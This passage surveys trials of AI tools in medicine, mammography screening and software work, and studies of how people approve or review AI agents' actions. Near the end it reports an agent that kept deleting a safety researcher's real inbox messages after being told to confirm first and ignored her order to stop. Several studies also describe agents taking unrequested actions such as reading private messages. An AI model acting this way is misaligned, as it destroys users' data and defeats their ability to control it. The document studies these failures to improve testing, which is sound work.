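Even so, clinicians rarely acted on the red alerts in the first month. Penda knew this because the software also ran silently for clinicians without access, and in both groups 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the users, asked clinicians to write their notes before sending patients on, and told each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed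 at 40% among those without it.

### What the 2025 study found

The study covered 39,849 visits from January 30 to April 18, 2025, although the published counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction once coaching had begun |
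|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the larger effects in the second period. That is plausible, but engineers were also improving the software's speed and instructions during the first month, and the intervals for the two periods overlap. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the software changes.

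The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. The published figures imply that reviewers found such errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.22 for treatment). OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

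In Penda's routine calls to patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Two deaths illustrate the difference between raising an alert and getting someone to act on it. A young adult with chest pain died in the group without access to the AI, after the software had raised several red alerts that staff could not see. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group. The software recommended oxygen, but staff may never have seen the alert because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

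### The 2026 trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested how the redesigned tool affected patient outcomes. Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Interviewers who didn't know which group patients were in phoned them after 3 and 14 days, and doctors from a panel of six judged each reported event.

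Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI but is compatible with no effect. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more).

The tool improved the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of the panel judging the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs without a positive test, and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the AI, which cost about 4 cents per patient to run.

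The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 28% of cases. The effect on patients may have been weak partly because clinicians did not use much of the good advice.

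Another possible reason is that the control group had already learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. If it drew on the same staff, about half of the control group had probably just used AI Consult for several weeks and may have kept some of the better habits. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI was safe, did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days, and probably has at most a modest benefit. The safety conclusion is limited because, as they acknowledge, the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds of death or hospitalisation could have been almost twice as high with AI.

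### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

News reports about treatment failures in the trial can seem to contradict each other. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio and was not statistically significant.

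An uneven mix of clinics can produce such a reversal. In this invented example, the AI group has fewer failures at both clinics but more in total:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 67 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

The total is higher with AI only because two thirds of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic, where the AI group did better.

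In the Penda trial, the AI and control groups were also spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, as one would expect if the clinic mix caused the reversal. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 independent findings. The adjusted result is still the better guide, because the raw one partly compares different clinics. Future trials could avoid much of this problem by randomising clinicians within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study.

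### How many patients would be enough

Researchers choose a trial's size from the smallest effect they want to be able to detect. For a fall in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

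| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, before clustering | Total with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 139,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues sized their trial to detect a fall by half, as in the first row, with extra patients to allow for losses. That was a very optimistic target for software that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the team, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, the same as the total in the last row.

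The totals also assume that each clinician contributes only 90 patients, so detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 360 clinicians. Enrolling more patients with the same 100 clinicians wouldn't be enough, because the trial would need the equivalent of 21,600 independent patients, and 100 clinicians can't provide the equivalent of more than 100/ρ, or about 17,800, however many patients they treat.

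### A new way to read mammograms in Sweden

Swedish women aged 40 to 74 regularly have screening mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a procedure in which most mammograms get only one reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determines how many radiologists read it. The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except for 306 whose images the AI could not score:

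| Score | Women | Radiologists | AI marks on suspicious areas | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but looked at the images before turning on the marks. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

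The trial therefore tested all these rules together with the software. Lång and colleagues hoped to benefit from the bias the scores would create, because radiologists may look harder at an image they know is high-risk and call back fewer healthy women when they know the image is low-risk. A clinic that used the same software to replace one of the two readers for every woman would be following a procedure the trial did not test, and couldn't assume the same results.

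The trial could randomise individual women because the software sorted their images into separate worklists after the examination. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group to read. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. The radiologists may have applied what they learned from the AI's marks when reading for the control group, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller.

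*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

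| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The new procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms did not rise significantly. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure met that limit. This result, called non-inferiority, does not establish that the AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reports a 12% reduction as a finding and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

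Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the following two years. This gap needs explaining because the women were assigned at random, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Standard screening might have found some of the extra cancers in a later round, in which case finding them earlier could help. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would do only harm. Lång and colleagues had raised this concern in their earlier analysis about in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and made up 23 of the 76. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two possibilities.

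### Better decisions and better outcomes

Trials can measure process, which is what clinicians do, such as whether they choose the right treatment, or outcomes, which are what happens to patients. In the Penda trial, ratings of the process improved, but the outcome did not clearly change.

This is partly because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Suppose every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and preventing 13% of the errors prevented 13% of the failures. The failure rate would still fall only from 2.0% to about 1.75%, the effect that takes 139,000 patients to detect. Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

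The process ratings may also be too favourable, because the reviewers judged written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers of notes with doctors who had seen the patients. At two clinics in Nigeria, community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

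After seeing the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and they said it was helpful. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led the health workers to drop some laboratory tests for malaria that would have been negative, but to order more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

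The Nigerian result is a reason for caution when judging care from notes, because a model can make a plan more complete and consistent without making it right for the patient. It doesn't prove that Penda's improvements were only in the notes, because Penda's clinicians could act on an alert during the visit, whereas in Nigeria the model commented on a finished plan. A Penda clinical officer told Michigan Public that a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

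Patients' own reports can also mislead. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need. Counting visits to other clinics as failures could therefore make better prescribing look worse. When the outcome that matters is too rare to measure reliably, researchers can at least choose process measures that don't depend on notes, for example by having a second doctor examine a random sample of patients.

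### When the model has changed

Trials take so long that the software has often changed by the time the results appear. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026. A newer version of its AI had been available to clinics since December 2024. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share of interval cancers given the top score was about the same, at 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one.

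Those averages don't show how scores changed for individual women. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score with the new version and 24 moved down from it. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 11 also moved down from the top score. Under MASAI's rules, a woman whose score fell from 10 to 9 would have her mammogram read by one radiologist instead of two. The new version also gave the top score to 31% of the women called back unnecessarily after screening, up from 25%. Radiologists might call back more healthy women if they trusted those scores.

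Rerunning stored images is still a sensible way to check whether an old trial applies to new software. If the new version scores at least as well and the reading rules stay the same, the trial's main result probably still applies. The MASAI team is keeping its images for this purpose. But rerunning stored images can't show how radiologists would react to different scores, so clinics would also need to monitor callbacks and interval cancers after an update.

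A language model needs more caution, because a new version may change the wording and number of its alerts as well as their accuracy. Agweyu and colleagues report that the Penda trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled in April. Trial reports should give the dates each version was in use. If a model has to change during a trial, researchers can compare the AI and control groups separately before and after the change. Each comparison is still randomised, but it covers fewer patients and is less precise.

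## Workflow tests of general-purpose AI outside medicine

Unlike the ward alert, a general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT has no fixed user, task or interface. One person may use it to correct code and another to plan a holiday, and its maker may replace it a month later. Nobody can list every critical task for such a product, so researchers test particular uses. Programming is a popular choice because they can often check the result by running the code.

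### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide safety evaluation into three layers. They use misinformation as an example:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its parts | How often does it produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People using the system for some purpose | Do readers believe them, and does a warning label help? |
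| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does trust in shared news sources fall? |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Workflow testing belongs mostly to the second, which includes team performance, but the boundaries are loose. Weidinger and colleagues place the study of Sepsis Watch nurses in the third layer because it examined the effect on a whole clinical setting.

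The team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that its members knew of by October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) describe a similar gap in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that red teams, who deliberately try to make a system fail, concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook its users and surroundings. By 2026 researchers had tested human interaction for some uses, as in the Oxford chatbot trial, but mostly in separate studies of a single use.

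Some evaluators try to account for users without recruiting any. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money from 1 to 7. Advice to highly vulnerable users, such as someone ill, isolated and in debt, scored about 5 when the judge had no information about the user and about 3 when it had the user's profile. The gap did not close when the questions included details that people said they would disclose. But a profile that mentions debts and illness gives the judge more dangers to find, and the team did not check its ratings against experts' on a large scale. Nobody acted on the advice, so the experiment only partly covers the second layer.

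### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

In early 2025 the research organisation METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) covers 16 developers working on 246 tasks in well-known software projects they regularly contributed to. The developers described each task before METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it, so they could not define smaller tasks for the AI condition.

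The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The confidence interval in METR (2026) runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but a 24% saving is very unlikely.

Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had helped. METR (2026) puts their average overestimate at 40 percentage points. A manager who relied on their opinion would have wrongly concluded that the tools saved time.

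*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which 96 Google engineers were given the same complex task. It estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The developers in METR's trial already knew their projects well, so AI may have had less to add. The tools and tasks also differed, so both results could be correct. Both trials measured speed, but programmers who work faster may also release more defects.

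### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

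Both later confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the study lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

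Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, for an average of 18.5%. If she withholds half of those 30 from the study, the measured saving will be about 13%, and if she withholds all of them, it will be 5%. Developers have more reason to withhold tasks as the tools improve, so the measured saving could stay small while the real saving grows.

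A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. But it could use only tasks that developers had submitted, so it can't show how much AI would have helped with the rest.

Another problem was timing tasks when developers used AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files and running programs. Developers often switched to another task while an agent worked, so it was hard to say how long either task had taken.

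METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer works with AI on every task or on none. Developers could then no longer hold back only the tasks that AI helps with most, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

Surveys do not need a comparison group working without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in February to April 2026 about their gains from AI. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. The difference is plausible because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a polished dashboard that adds little to a project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported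 the smallest gains in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many respondents came from its own networks, so the survey is weak evidence about programmers in general.

### From a real use to a test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to involve people in AI testing more systematically. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in one evaluation, and issued a pilot report in 2025.

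In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, have since proposed a way to decide what such tests should cover. They start with a worksheet for recording the use, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the good and bad effects, and the measures of success. They discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from US financial services, who supplied six broad uses, including call centre support and defence against cyberattacks.

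The team then used a language model to expand these uses into 107 scenarios in three steps. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a short story and an objective for the testers. Researchers checked the output after every step so that the model didn't build a detailed but useless scenario from an unrealistic title.

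One of the 107 is "phishing email triage". Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. The first three rows below follow the published list, and the others are an invented completion using the team's categories:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Sector and use | Financial services; defence against cyberattacks |
| Title | Phishing email triage |
| Description | AI sorts suspicious emails, flags likely phishing and puts the most urgent first |
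| Direct user | A security analyst near the end of a shift |
| Indirect users | Staff who report emails; customers whose money is at risk |
| Intended outcome | The analyst stops dangerous emails sooner |
| Benefit | Less time spent on harmless emails |
| Risk | The analyst never opens a dangerous email that the AI ranked low |
| Story | With 60 emails left and 20 minutes to go, the analyst sees a low-ranked invoice from a known supplier, whose bank details have changed |
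| Objective | Find out whether the analyst checks the invoice before anyone pays it |
| Measures | Share of phishing emails stopped; time taken; harmless emails blocked |

Testers could turn this into an experiment by giving analysts 10 phishing emails among the 60, with or without the AI's ranking. Suppose analysts without AI stop 70% of the phishing emails. With AI, they stop 95% of the nine that it flags but only 20% of the tenth, the invoice. The average rises from 70% to 87.5%, but if the invoice is for a million dollars, the bank may be worse off with the AI.

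Choong and colleagues wrote their scenarios for red teams, although they say the method would also suit field tests. A red team that only tries to get emails past the AI would not learn what the analyst does. The paper describes how to build scenarios but reports no results from using them. All six uses are internal, perhaps because the experts were reluctant to discuss systems that deal directly with customers.

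### People who approve an agent's actions

Developers often design AI agents to ask permission before doing something risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", which resembles alert fatigue.

Like a high override rate, the 97% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only those 30 approves 97%, and so does one who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one. To tell these reviewers apart, testers have to plant dangerous requests and count how many each reviewer stops.

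According to Hyrax, Anthropic ran a workflow test in which testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic checker stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was making the automatic checker its default for many users.

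Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A reviewer who stops 90% of the dangerous requests lets one through, while a reviewer who stops 13.6% lets almost nine through. A company's written procedures would describe the same human check in both cases.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before it starts work. People may read plans more carefully than single commands. But they may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

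Writing rules in advance could reduce the number of approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only the actions that an automatic checker referred to them, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

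| How people controlled the assistant | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automatic checker referred some | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, perhaps because having set rules made them feel protected. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so these self-reports did not reveal the difference between them.

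The experiment may overstate how much people missed. Almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but many travellers would welcome such a call. Participants also had no real money or messages at risk. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

### People who review finished work

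Many users let an agent finish before they check the result. According to The Decoder, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described setting limits beforehand or reviewing the result afterwards, depending on risk, trust and time pressure.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such reviews work. Each of 36 programmers completed six short tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

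Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review finds more defects.

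A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

More information about what an agent did does not necessarily help people catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who could read a detailed list of a computer-using agent's steps still missed small errors with important consequences.

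### Adapting the medical methods

Testers who can't list every task can still identify critical ones by starting from consequences that would be serious in almost any use. Yan's four categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. All seven unrequested actions in the experiment fell into these categories, but Yan wrote both the categories and the actions. A real agent may do something harmful that no category covers, so testers should also check its logs for unexpected actions.

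The method of planting errors transfers almost unchanged from medicine, and it lets testers calculate the same reliance measures as in experiments with doctors. As in those experiments, errors tend to be unusually common. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, and agents' code was defective in four of every six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Testers need to replace old planted errors with ones that current models make, or they will measure how well people catch mistakes that no longer happen.

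Close calls are worth recording too, such as when someone approves a deletion and then restores the file. But an agent can act faster than a person can intervene. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A test should therefore include attempts to stop the agent halfway and to undo what it has done.

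The method of choosing participants needs to change more. A device maker can recruit 15 people from each intended group of users, but almost anyone may use a general-purpose model. A company can at least test the people it gives the tool to. If it tested only its best programmers, it would probably overestimate how many defects its beginners would catch.

A single final test also makes little sense for a model that changes every month. As with the mammography software, a company could rerun stored cases on each new version and repeat the human part when the model's errors or requests for permission change noticeably. Suppose an old model leaves defects in 30 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers catch 40% of them, so 18 reach customers. A new model leaves defects in only 20, but reviewers catch just 5% of them because the defects are harder to spot and the reviewers have come to trust the model, so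 19 reach customers.
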